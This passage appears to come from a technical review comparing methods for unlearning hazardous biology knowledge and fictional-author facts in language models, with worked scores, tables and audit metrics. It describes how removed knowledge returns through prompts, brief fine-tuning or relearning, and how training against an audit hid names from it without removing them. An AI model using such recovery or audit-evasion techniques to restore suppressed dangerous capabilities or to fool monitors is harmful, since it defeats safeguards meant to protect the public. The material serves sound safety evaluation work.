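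The methods' settings still differ. GradDiff, ELM and representation rerouting trained adapters, while the other five changed the model's own weights, though RMU changed only those in three layers. Learning rates ranged from 0.000005 for RepNoise to 0.0002 for ELM, a factor of 40. Some of this variation is unavoidable, because a rate that suits a small adapter can wreck a whole model. Even so, each result reflects how Che and colleagues tuned the method.

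### The unlearning score, worked through

The best RMU checkpoint shows how the unlearning score sets forgetting against damage. MT-Bench has the largest weight in the utility measure because it is the only one of the three tests that requires fluent writing. For the starting model $M$ and the RMU checkpoint $M'$, utility (from MMLU, AGIEval and MT-Bench, in that order) is

$$U(M)=\tfrac14(0.64)+\tfrac14(0.41)+\tfrac12(0.78)=0.6525,$$

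$$U(M')=\tfrac14(0.59)+\tfrac14(0.42)+\tfrac12(0.68)=0.5925.$$

RMU lowered biology accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, so its score is

$$S(M')=\frac{(0.70-0.26)-(0.6525-0.5925)}{0.70-0.25}=\frac{0.44-0.06}{0.45}=0.84.$$

Five of the six points of lost utility come from MT-Bench.

TAR lowered biology accuracy almost as far, to 0.28. But its utility fell by 38 points, so its unlearning score is only (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45 = 0.09. The lowest possible MT-Bench score is 0.1 on this scale, so TAR and GradDiff are both close to the bottom. A model that guessed on every multiple-choice question and wrote gibberish would have an unlearning score of −0.06. Both checkpoints' scores are much closer to that than to the scores of any of the other six.

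The damage would have been easy to miss without the writing test. TAR lost ten points each on MMLU and AGIEval, which is bad but not ruinous. If utility were the average of those two tests, TAR would score 0.71 and GradDiff 0.77, about level with RMU+LAT at 0.78. Anyone who compares checkpoints only by multiple-choice accuracy could therefore rate a model that can barely write a sentence as a reasonable success.

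Ruined checkpoints are common in other comparisons too. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested unlearning on four models and classed 13 checkpoints as globally destructive. Eleven had fallen to chance on general ability, and the other two had lost 14 points. Another 12 checkpoints had hardly changed, and 11 of these scored within about a point of the base model on every set of questions.

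A shared base model also simplifies the ranking. Its accuracy and utility are the same constants in every score, so the order of the methods depends only on each checkpoint's utility minus its biology accuracy. Dividing by 0.45 changes the size of the scores but not their order, so it would matter only in a comparison across base models.

The table gives the results that Che and colleagues published for the best checkpoint of each method. The first recovery column shows the highest biology accuracy they recovered with prompts alone, and the second shows the highest they recovered by altering the model. PB&J is called K-FADE in the journal version of the paper.

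| Method | Unlearning score | Biology accuracy | After recovery by prompt | After recovery by altering the model | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
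| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

Some of these gaps are too small to be meaningful. WMDP has just under 1,300 biology questions, so a checkpoint with an accuracy near 0.26 has a sampling error of about 1.2 percentage points. Dividing by 0.45 gives an error of nearly 0.03 on the unlearning score, not counting any error in the utility tests. Representation rerouting and ELM, at 0.96 and 0.95, are therefore tied, and so are PB&J and RMU. The gap between the top six methods and the bottom two is far too large for sampling error to explain.

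### Recovery changes the order

Che and colleagues then used eleven tests to try to recover the biology knowledge. Five change only the prompt, and the other six alter the model, for example by disturbing its internal representations, deleting some weights or training it briefly.

The ranking changed almost completely after the models were altered. TAR, which had been last by unlearning score, moved to first, with the lowest accuracy after recovery, 0.36. RMU came next at 0.57. ELM fell from second place to last because its accuracy returned to 0.71, the same as the starting model's under the same kind of test. Judging by these questions, a little tampering could restore everything ELM had removed.

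Most of the unlearning withstood prompting. No method's best checkpoint rose above 0.39, whereas the starting model reached 0.75. The best method therefore depends on who will have the weights. For a company that lets users send prompts but keeps its model private, representation rerouting looks best, because it scored 0.28 after the strongest prompt and lost almost no utility. For a developer who publishes the weights, RMU is the best of the usable models, though it still recovered 31 of the 44 points it had lost.

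A single training step was enough to restore more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues write that none of their fine-tuning tests took more than 16 steps, although their list of settings includes some of 25 and 50. TAR's 0.36 may also be slightly too low. It is eight points above TAR's accuracy before the tests, but Che and colleagues report elsewhere that one of nine fine-tuning tests raised that accuracy by more than ten points.

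They call TAR's resistance "unremarkable", since the model was too damaged to be useful. This is right as advice on which checkpoint to use, but damage alone does not explain the resistance. GradDiff started from the same model and scored within two points of TAR on all three utility tests, yet it went back up to 0.67. Something in TAR's training, or in this run of it, made the knowledge harder to recover. That would be much harder to conclude if the two checkpoints had different base models.

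Comparing RMU with RMU+LAT comes closest to a controlled experiment. Che and colleagues list the same layers, learning rate, batch size, retain weight and steering coefficient for both, so the only listed difference is RMU+LAT's adversarial perturbations. These are supposed to make unlearning more robust, but RMU+LAT reached 0.64 after recovery and RMU reached 0.57. However, RMU+LAT had forgotten less before recovery, and the two gained almost the same amount, 32 points for RMU+LAT and 31 for RMU. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the perturbations slowed recovery, and weak evidence that they made unlearning worse.

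One objection to all the recovery figures is that a test might teach the model something instead of uncovering what it already knows. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found a prompt that raised the accuracy of an ordinary Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct model on the biology questions from 39.9% to 53.8%. That model had not undergone unlearning, so it had no suppressed knowledge to restore. They found the prompt using a copy of the model trained on the test questions, and they argue that the prompt carried information about the answers.

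The starting model in the table is a partial check on whether the tests that alter a model teach it biology. It gained only one point under those tests, so they apparently taught it very little. However, a model that had truly forgotten the subject would have had more to learn and might have gained more. The right control would be a retain-only model, which WMDP lacks.

The design also allows a comparison of the recovery tests, since each was run on the same 65 models. The better of two fine-tuning tests recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt-based tests on 64 of them, and at least as much as the UK AI Security Institute's secret prompt-based attack on 60. An evaluator who can alter a model therefore gets a fairly cautious estimate of what clever prompts might extract from it, at least among descendants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89%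 of the variation in how much the eleven tests recovered, but Che and colleagues weighted each model by its unlearning score in that analysis, so the ruined TAR and GradDiff checkpoints had little influence.

### A second biology test

The models' WMDP scores matter only if they reflect broader knowledge of dangerous biology. Che and colleagues ran the models on the UK AI Security Institute's own evaluation of such knowledge, which used different questions. Accuracy on the two tests had a correlation of 0.64, so WMDP accuracy accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other score.

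To see whether the recovery results added anything, they first used WMDP accuracy to predict each model's score on the Institute's test. They then checked whether the remaining error was related to how much knowledge the recovery tests had brought back on WMDP. The relation was weak for most recovery tests, except deleting weights and further training on harmless text. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering can be informative about other attacks on the same task, but not necessarily about other tasks.

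The correlation of 0.64 probably overstates how well WMDP identifies the best checkpoints. It comes from all 65 models, including checkpoints saved early in each run, which presumably retained most of their biology knowledge. Almost any biology test could easily distinguish those from thoroughly unlearned models. The eight checkpoints in the table all have accuracies between 0.24 and 0.32, and differences within such a narrow range may be a poor guide to how they would rank on the Institute's questions.

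The forget set also matches the WMDP questions only loosely. *SHRED* (2026) took the long words from each correct answer and searched for them in the forget texts. It found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones. These figures overstate the overlap, because many of the word matches were coincidental. *SHRED* concludes that a substantial fraction of the questions depend on knowledge from outside the forget texts.

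Giving every method the same forget set does not solve this problem. Suppose one method removes exactly what the 1,600 passages contain, and another damages the model's knowledge of biology in general. The second could well have the lower WMDP accuracy. The damage would count against it only to the extent that it lowered the model's scores on MMLU, AGIEval or MT-Bench, and most questions in those tests are not about biology.

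### Choosing an option or writing an answer

All the biology accuracies in the table come from multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) points out that this is normal for work on removing capabilities. But a user who wants dangerous information would ask an open-ended question, without supplying four possible answers.

Feng and colleagues tested whether the format matters. They took Zephyr-7B and versions of it unlearned with RMU and NPO, so the base model was again the same throughout. They used the first 100 WMDP questions on each of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and counted an answer as correct in three different ways:

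- **Choose:** the correct letter is more probable than the other three letters.
- **Option:** the correct letter is more probable than every other token in the model's vocabulary.
- **Generate:** the model writes out the text of the correct answer.

Each question was tested by searching for a short string of extra tokens that would make the model answer correctly, and the attempt counted as a success if the string was short enough. The results therefore measure how easily the knowledge can be extracted by adding tokens.

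The same models and questions gave different results under three ways of testing. When the models had to choose an answer, both unlearned versions scored only slightly below the original, which suggests that neither method did much. Under the option rule, both scored far below it, with RMU slightly lower, which makes both methods look effective. When the models had to generate the answer, RMU scored below the original and NPO scored above it, as if unlearning with NPO had made the knowledge easier to extract.

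A model can stop replying with a letter but still rank the correct letter above the other three, in which case it fails under the option rule and passes under the choose rule. Some of what the option rule counts as forgetting is therefore a change in how the model starts its reply.

The claim that NPO made things worse is less secure than it looks, because only the success rate supports it. Feng and colleagues also report a compression ratio for the generated answers, which is the length of the answer divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. A lower ratio means that the answer is harder to extract. On the biology questions, the median was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 for NPO and 1.25 for RMU, so by this measure NPO made the knowledge harder to extract, though less so than RMU. With 100 questions, sampling alone can also shift a success rate by five points. RMU did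 better than NPO on generated answers by both measures.

The two methods also had different forget sets. The RMU model had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity, while the main NPO model had unlearned only biology, so the biology results are the fairer comparison. In a separate relearning experiment, the NPO model had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and the RMU model from full papers. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when its format matched the one used for unlearning. So even if two checkpoints share a base model and a subject, one can look more fragile because the tester retrained it on text in the format used to unlearn it.

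None of the models had unlearned chemistry, so the chemistry questions are a useful control. On the two letter-based measures, RMU did about as well on chemistry as the original model, and NPO did worse. At least part of NPO's apparent forgetting of biology is therefore probably more general damage to the model.

The answer format also affects recovery. After further training, the unlearned models regained roughly their original accuracy when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' text. NPO in particular stayed low in the text comparison. An optimised prompt gave 53.9% on the biology questions with letters and 26.3% when the model had to write its answers. ELM's return to 0.71 in the study by Che and colleagues shows that the model could pick the right letters again, but not whether it could explain the biology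 in its own words.

Even a small change to the multiple-choice format can reveal a large difference between two methods. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biology questions and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the options. The original model picked the new option 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. *Leak@k* treats this as evidence that NPO is robust, but also reports that the NPO model often writes gibberish. Preferring "I don't know" doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a model that still has the knowledge could prefer it too, as could a model too damaged to use what it knows.

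### One run, and its best save

Each method had only one run, so a different seed might change any of these numbers. The largest gaps are unlikely to disappear. TAR, for example, would lose its lead after recovery only if a new run moved its accuracy by about 20 points relative to RMU's. But the order in the middle of the table could easily change, since PB&J, RMU+LAT, RepNoise, representation rerouting and GradDiff all lie between 0.64 and 0.67 after recovery.

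Luck may also make the checkpoints in the table look better than they are, since Che and colleagues picked the best of each run's eight using the same tests whose results they report. If all eight were equally good and their sampling errors were independent, the best would look about 0.04 better than it is. The effect may differ between methods. A run that keeps improving until the end has only one or two checkpoints likely to be picked, while a run that levels off early has several, and so more chances of a lucky result.

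The choice of checkpoint matters even more for the recovery results. Che and colleagues selected each checkpoint for its balance of forgetting and utility before any attempt at recovery. Another checkpoint from the same run might have resisted recovery better with slightly lower utility, and a developer who planned to publish the weights would prefer that one. The scores of all 64 checkpoints are public, so a reader can select differently, for example by taking the checkpoint of each method that has lost about five points of utility. That would also make the comparison between RMU and RMU+LAT fairer.

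Che and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and that other models may behave differently. For example, RMU's lead over ELM after recovery might not hold on Mistral or Qwen. This limitation matters little to someone who needs to unlearn biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, for whom a second run of each method would be more useful than a second base model.

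## What can hundreds of checkpoints show that a few cannot?

The LLM-GAT release has one run per method, while the OpenUnlearning grid has 20 to 27 runs for each of eight methods. The grid's runs for each method use different settings, but all of them share a starting model and a forget set. Dorna and colleagues built the grid mainly to test which metrics are trustworthy. Other groups have since searched the same checkpoints for knowledge that ordinary metrics miss, and their results show how much checkpoints made with the same method can differ.

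### Can a metric detect the facts?

Dorna and colleagues needed to know what a model had learned before they could use it to test a metric. Of their 60 reference models, 30 learned the facts about the 20 forget-set authors in training and 30 did not. Each group of 30 covers every combination of three versions of the training data, five learning rates and two checkpoints, saved after five and ten epochs.

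They define a metric's faithfulness as its AUC, short for area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{p\in P}\sum_{n\in N}\Big(\mathbf 1[m(p)>m(n)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[m(p)=m(n)]\Big).$$

Here $P$ is the set of models with the facts, $N$ is the set without them, and $m$ is the metric. $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, and a tie counts as half. An AUC of 1 means that the metric separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, has an AUC of 0.79, so in roughly one pair out of five the model that never learned the facts gets the higher score.

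Two other metrics did much better. Extraction Strength measures how much of an answer the model can complete without help. The tester supplies the question and the first $k$ tokens of the correct answer, and looks for the smallest $k$ at which the model writes the rest exactly. For an answer $y$ with $|y|$ tokens,

$$\text{ES}=1-\frac{k}{|y|}.$$

Suppose the answer to a question about Carmen Montenegro's genre has 20 tokens. A model that completes the answer from the question alone has an Extraction Strength of 1, and one that completes it only when also given the first 15 tokens has an Extraction Strength of 0.25.

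Truth Ratio is a relative of the ratio behind TOFU's forget quality, but Dorna and colleagues turned it round so that a higher value means more knowledge:

$$\text{Truth Ratio}=\frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct})+p(\text{wrong})},$$

where the two probabilities belong to a paraphrase of the correct answer and to a wrong answer of the same form. A model with no preference between them scores 0.5.

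Truth Ratio had the highest faithfulness of the twelve metrics, at 0.95, and Extraction Strength had 0.92. With 30 models on each side, the sampling error of an AUC this high is about 0.03, so the test can't reliably rank these two against each other, though it can rank both above ROUGE.

None of the 60 reference models has gone through unlearning, so a high AUC shows only that a metric can distinguish a model that learned the facts from one that never did. An unlearned checkpoint may still store the facts but no longer output them. Dorna and colleagues use a second set of tests for that case.

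### Does the verdict hold after the model changes?

They took the unlearned checkpoints that scored as successful on a metric, changed them in two ways, and measured them again. One change was quantization to 4 bits, which users also apply to fit a model on a smaller GPU. Quantization adds no information about Carmen Montenegro, so it should not raise a metric's estimate of the model's knowledge. The other change was relearning, which meant training for one epoch on the whole forget set. Relearning does supply the facts, so every model should improve. They therefore checked whether the unlearned model improved faster than the retain-only model, for which the facts are new.

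$$Q=\min\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{after}}},\,1\right),\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{ret}}^{\text{after}}-m_{\text{ret}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{after}}-m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{before}}},\,1\right)$$

$Q$ is the score for quantization and $R$ the score for relearning. The subscripts mark the unlearned and the retain-only model. (The paper prints the fraction in $Q$ the other way up, but its text penalises scores that rise, which requires this form.)

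Suppose that both models start with a ROUGE score of 0.40, and that relearning raises the retain-only model's score to 0.50 and the unlearned model's to 0.80. Then $R$ is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. This low value counts against ROUGE, because the two models had the same score before relearning even though one still had most of the knowledge.

Dorna and colleagues use the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$ as a robustness score, and the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness as the overall score. Extraction Strength came first overall with 0.85, scoring 0.95 on quantization and 0.68 on relearning. Truth Ratio was the most faithful metric and scored 0.92 on quantization, but it was one of the worst predictors of how quickly the facts would return. Its relearning score was only 0.43, which left it with 0.73 overall. Paraphrased probability, the probability of a reworded correct answer, scored 0.98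 on relearning but only 0.71 on faithfulness.

An uninformative metric can score well above zero on this scale. A metric that gave every model the same number would have an AUC of 0.5, and its overall score would be 0.67 if its robustness counted as perfect. Membership inference by loss, which uses a model's loss to predict whether a text was in its training data, scored 0.66 overall. Its faithfulness was excellent (0.93), but quantization often reversed its result.

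Dorna and colleagues also tested each metric on a different set of checkpoints. Besides the ruined models, they left out every checkpoint that still retained the facts according to that metric. This is useful for checking whether a metric can be trusted when it indicates that the facts are gone, but two robustness scores may describe different models. For quantization, they used only checkpoints with a learning rate of 0.00001, because the effect is strongest there. That is at most 122 of the 398 checkpoints, based on the published grid. They left a third test, which read the facts from a middle layer, out of the ranking because nearly every metric got a perfect score.

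### The Unlearning Depth Score

All twelve of these metrics measure what a model writes or the probability it assigns to a text. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which instead uses the network's internal activations. Activation patching means replacing part of one computation with the matching part of another and observing how the result changes. UDS uses three models: the starting model, the retain-only model and the unlearned checkpoint. For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the procedure has four steps.

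1. Give the starting model the question and the opening words of the answer, and record the log-probability of "historical fiction".
2. Run the retain-only model on the same text. Copy its representation at one layer into the starting model and let the starting model's remaining layers finish the job. The log-probability falls, because the copied representation lacks the fact. Repeat this for every layer $l$ and call the fall $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$.
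3. Do the same with the unlearned checkpoint's representations and call the fall $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$. If the checkpoint has lost the fact, this fall should be as large as the one in step 2. If the fact is still there, the later layers of the starting model can use it, and the log-probability hardly falls.
4. Divide the second fall by the first at each layer, limit the ratio to between 0 and 1, and average over the layers, with more weight on layers where the first fall was large:

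$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l\;\text{clip}\!\left(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l/\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l,\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l}.$$

The sums cover only layers where $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$ exceeds 0.05, since smaller drops are mostly noise. A checkpoint's score is the average over the forget-set questions. It is 0 if the knowledge is intact and 1 if the checkpoint has no more of it than the retain-only model.

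Lee and colleagues give the example of an IdkDPO checkpoint and a question whose answer is "historical fiction". At layer 13, the retain-only representation lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.30 and the unlearned one lowered it by 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The score for the whole question was 0.21, so most of the fact was still there. But the same fact appeared 80% erased under the logit lens, an older technique that decodes each layer's representation directly into words. IdkDPO had apparently changed the representations enough to disrupt direct decoding but not enough to stop the later layers from using them.

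The score is also close to ideal on models that never went through unlearning. Lee and colleagues applied it to models trained without 2 of the 20 authors and to models trained without 10, for which the ideal scores would be about 0.10 and 0.50. The models with one billion weights scored 0.15 and 0.50, and those with eight billion scored 0.10 and 0.46.

#### Downloaded or retrained?

The main test of UDS used 150 unlearned models from eight methods, which Lee and colleagues most likely downloaded from the 398 released models. They write on the project page that all the unlearned checkpoints "are from the Open-Unlearning framework". This could mean that they only used the software and trained new models, and the paper describes the models only as the product of hyperparameter sweeps. But all 150 combinations of settings also occur in the released grid, including the two saves per run.

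They compared UDS with 19 other metrics, including the twelve that Dorna and colleagues had tested, and changed the robustness formulas. The original ones penalise a metric only if its score rises too much. But quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whatever it knows, and the original formula counts that as stability. The new formulas penalise movement in both directions:

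$$Q'=1-\frac{|m^{\text{after}}-m^{\text{before}}|}{|m^{\text{after}}|+|m^{\text{before}}|},\qquad R'=1-\frac{|d_u-d_r|}{|d_u|+|d_r|},$$

where $d_u$ and $d_r$ are the changes in the metric's score during relearning, for the unlearned and the retain-only model. The table compares selected results from the two tests.

| Metric | Faithfulness, Dorna and colleagues | Relearning, Dorna and colleagues | Overall, Dorna and colleagues | Faithfulness, Lee and colleagues | Relearning, Lee and colleagues | Overall, Lee and colleagues |
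|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Membership inference by loss | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Logit lens | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| UDS | – | – | – | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

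UDS came first on faithfulness (0.971) and overall (0.951). Its lead over Truth Ratio on faithfulness is within sampling error, but it has a real advantage in relearning. Lee and colleagues designed both UDS and the formulas used to score it, though the faithfulness result does not depend on those formulas. UDS also uses a retain-only model, which most of its competitors do not. This seems to matter little for ranking checkpoints, because a version without step 2 ranked the 150 models in almost the same order.

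Extraction Strength was the best of the output-based metrics in both tests, which makes it a fairly safe choice for TOFU. The order below it is much less stable, with membership inference behind Truth Ratio in the first test and well ahead in the second. The new formulas penalize a score that rises too fast less than the old ones did. If the score doubles after quantization, for example, $Q$ is 0.5 and the new $Q'$ is 0.67. Truth Ratio's drop from 0.43 to 0.23 on relearning must therefore have another cause, such as checkpoints whose score rose too little or a different selection of checkpoints.

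Checkpoints that scored the same on other metrics sometimes differed in UDS. All the IdkNLL checkpoints scored about zero on the membership tests that use the retain-only model as a reference, but their UDS ranged from 0.04 to 0.25. In one of them, erasure was much deeper for yes-or-no questions (0.62) than for names, titles or descriptions (all below 0.05). Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a kind of negation when the answer is "yes", but that when the answer is a book title, the training changes only what the model writes.

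### An audit of all 398 checkpoints

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined every unlearned checkpoint in the release. Their audit, J-Access, tests whether a forgotten author's name can still be decoded from the internal representations of a model that no longer outputs it. They ask questions about one of the 20 authors that don't name that author, and keep only those where the checkpoint's response also omits the name. They then decode the representations in a band of middle and late layers. A question counts as a hit if any piece of the name is among the ten highest-ranked tokens at any of the layers and positions they check.

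The decoding uses a Jacobian lens. Whereas the logit lens treats a middle layer's representation as if it were the final one, the Jacobian lens first applies an estimate of what the later layers would do to it:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_\ell}\right],\qquad z_\ell=W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$, and $h_T$ is the representation at a later target layer. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change in $h_\ell$ affects $h_T$, averaged over ordinary text. Norm is the model's usual rescaling step before output, and the matrix $W_U$ converts a representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores, $z_\ell$, rank the tokens.

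The share of hits means little by itself, because a model that never met an author can still come up with a common first name. Song and colleagues therefore place each checkpoint between two references:

$$\text{J-Access}(\theta)=\frac{A(\theta)-A(\theta_g)}{A(\theta_0)-A(\theta_g)},$$

where $A$ is the share of hits, $\theta$ the checkpoint, $\theta_0$ the starting model and $\theta_g$ the retain-only model. If the starting model has hits on 60% of the questions, the retain-only model on 10% and the checkpoint on 45%, the score is 35/50, or 0.70. (These numbers are invented.) A score of 0 matches the retain-only model and 1 matches the starting model, and values outside that range are possible. All three shares come from the same questions, but the checkpoint's own silence decides which questions those are, so two checkpoints with equal scores may have faced different ones.

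Of the 398 checkpoints, 85% had more hits than the retain-only model, and 73% had significantly more after a correction for the number of tests. The median score was 0.69, so the typical checkpoint had moved less than a third of the way from the starting model to the retain-only one.

| Method | Above the retain-only level | Significantly above | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |
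| IdkDPO | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
| GradDiff | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| AltPO | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
| RMU | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| UNDIAL | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| IdkNLL | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

If checkpoints were exactly at the retain-only level, about half would land above it by chance, so the 46% for NPO is not concerning. The 26% is concerning because it means that about a quarter of the NPO checkpoints still hold readable names, although the typical one does not. The medians are also unreliable for ranking the methods because they include every poor setting in the grid.

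Several checks suggest that J-Access measures something real. The signal disappeared for similar authors who were not in the models' training data, and it stayed when Song and colleagues refitted the lens to models after unlearning. It also agreed with UDS, in that checkpoints with more readable names tended to have shallower erasure. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to +1, was −0.72.

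#### Does it predict recovery?

A readable name matters in practice if it makes the knowledge easier to restore. Song and colleagues chose a subset of checkpoints covering the eight methods and different levels of forgetting, retrained each one on some of the forgotten authors, and tested it on the others. A fact counted as revived if the ROUGE score of its answer was less than half of the starting model's before retraining and at least half afterward. They gave the retain-only model the same training and subtracted its revival rate to exclude ordinary learning.

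The correlation between J-Access before the training and this excess revival was +0.35. It was +0.33 after controlling for forget quality and utility, and +0.45 when comparing only checkpoints from the same method. A version of the score that includes a check for words from the answers had a stronger correlation, +0.71 within methods. Checkpoints with higher J-Access also tended to recover in fewer steps (correlation −0.70).

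Among the checkpoints that count as behaviourally successful, the correlation with excess revival was only +0.18. These checkpoints matter most to users, since nobody would deploy a model that fails the ordinary tests. To count a checkpoint as successful, Song and colleagues required a forget quality above only 0.01, while TOFU's usual threshold is 0.05. Some weakening is expected when the range of models is narrower, but a correlation of 0.18 is of little help to someone choosing between two checkpoints that both look good.

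The score also failed to predict which individual facts would return after retraining. Song and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing. The best alternative, the probability of the answer before retraining, reached only 0.58. They suggest that unlearning disables a shared route for retrieving the facts. If so, retraining on a few authors would reopen the route for all of them, and the traces of a particular fact would be of little help in predicting whether it returns.

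### How far apart are two checkpoints of one method?

The most important result for comparing methods comes from a smaller part of the study. Song and colleagues applied the same retraining to GradDiff and RMU configurations that scored as deeply erased on UDS and to others that scored as shallowly erased.

| Configuration | J-Access | UDS | Utility | Revival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.025 |
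| GradDiff, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.800 |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | – | 0.000 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | – | 0.695 |

The two GradDiff configurations had revival rates of 2.5% and 80%, and the two RMU configurations had rates of 0% and 69.5%. The configurations in each pair share a method, starting model and forget set, and differ only in their settings and perhaps in the epoch at which they were saved.

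The deep GradDiff checkpoint is 67 percentage points better than the shallow RMU checkpoint, but the deep RMU checkpoint is 80 points better than the shallow GradDiff one. The methods differ by 2.5 points when both checkpoints are deep and by 10.5 when both are shallow. The choice of checkpoint therefore matters far more here than the choice of method, so one checkpoint is not enough to represent a method.

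For GradDiff, the deep configuration both forgot more thoroughly and had higher utility than the shallow one. A user who knew only the name of the method could not have known this.

These pairs show the range rather than the typical spread, because Song and colleagues chose them for their very high or very low depth scores. But they did not choose them for their revival rates, so the gap is not just a result of picking the best and worst outcomes. The choice of checkpoint also matters in less extreme cases. When Lee and colleagues selected checkpoints by their outputs, the best NPO checkpoint had a UDS of 0.62, below SimNPO's 0.74. When they included UDS in the selection, they got an NPO checkpoint trained with a higher learning rate, with a UDS of about 0.82.

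The variation across settings on TOFU is a reason for caution about the LLM-GAT results. After recovery, the six usable methods had biology accuracies between 0.57 and 0.71, a range of 14 points, and the starting model is only 45 points above chance. The task and the test are different, so the variation may not carry over to WMDP. But if settings matter even half as much there, another run of each method could reverse the order of the methods.

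J-Access would not have replaced the retraining test in this comparison. Song and colleagues also trained their own models with one unlearning objective. These had a J-Access of 0.67 and a revival rate of 28%, while the shallow GradDiff configuration had nearly the same J-Access and a revival rate of 80%. This fits the higher correlation within methods. J-Access is better at comparing two GradDiff checkpoints than at comparing a GradDiff checkpoint with one from another method.

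Those models were trained to test what happens when J-Access becomes an optimization target. Adding a penalty on readable names lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, but it raised the revival rate from 28% to 39% and left UDS almost unchanged. The penalty had made the names harder to read with the lens without removing them from the models. The comparison used three seeds per setting, and utility also fell slightly, but the revival rate rose at both penalty strengths. The audit is therefore informative about the OpenUnlearning checkpoints partly because nobody trained them to pass it. If a developer used J-Access in training, the released models would need a different test.

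### One task and one small model

All 398 checkpoints come from a single model with one billion weights and concern the same 20 invented authors. The starting model learned about them during brief fine-tuning, and unlearning may work differently on knowledge acquired from many sources in pretraining. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that TOFU may not reflect realistic learning or unlearning, and that their findings should be tested on other tasks and methods.

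A later study, *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the ranking of metrics does change with the task. It ran a similar test on models that process both images and text. Of its 13 metrics, the most reliable overall was BLEU, which counts the word sequences an answer shares with the correct one. This is surprising because ROUGE, which also measures overlap, did poorly in the earlier study. The two studies do not contradict each other about the best metric, since *Open-MMUnlearning* does not include Extraction Strength. Its most faithful metric was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the kind used for TOFU's forget quality, which did less well on robustness, as Truth Ratio also had.

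The checkpoints are not independent either, because OpenUnlearning released two saves of every run. If the two saves correlate at 0.8, as assumed earlier for the LLM-GAT runs, the 398 checkpoints give about as much information as 221 independent ones. Neighbouring settings probably produce similar models too, which would lower that number further. A correlation such as +0.35 is therefore less certain than it would be with 398 independent checkpoints.

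The share of checkpoints that exceed the retain-only level, 85%, also depends on the grid, and might have been lower with higher learning rates. The large gaps within GradDiff and RMU depend less on the grid, because two sufficiently different checkpoints are enough to establish them.

The checkpoints from 9parthupman include GradDiff and RMU at more than one strength, so they would allow a first check of whether the variation within methods also appears at eight billion weights. If relearning separated the stronger and weaker versions as sharply as it separated the deep and shallow configurations, that variation would not be limited to small models.

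## What goes wrong when the checkpoints come from different model families?

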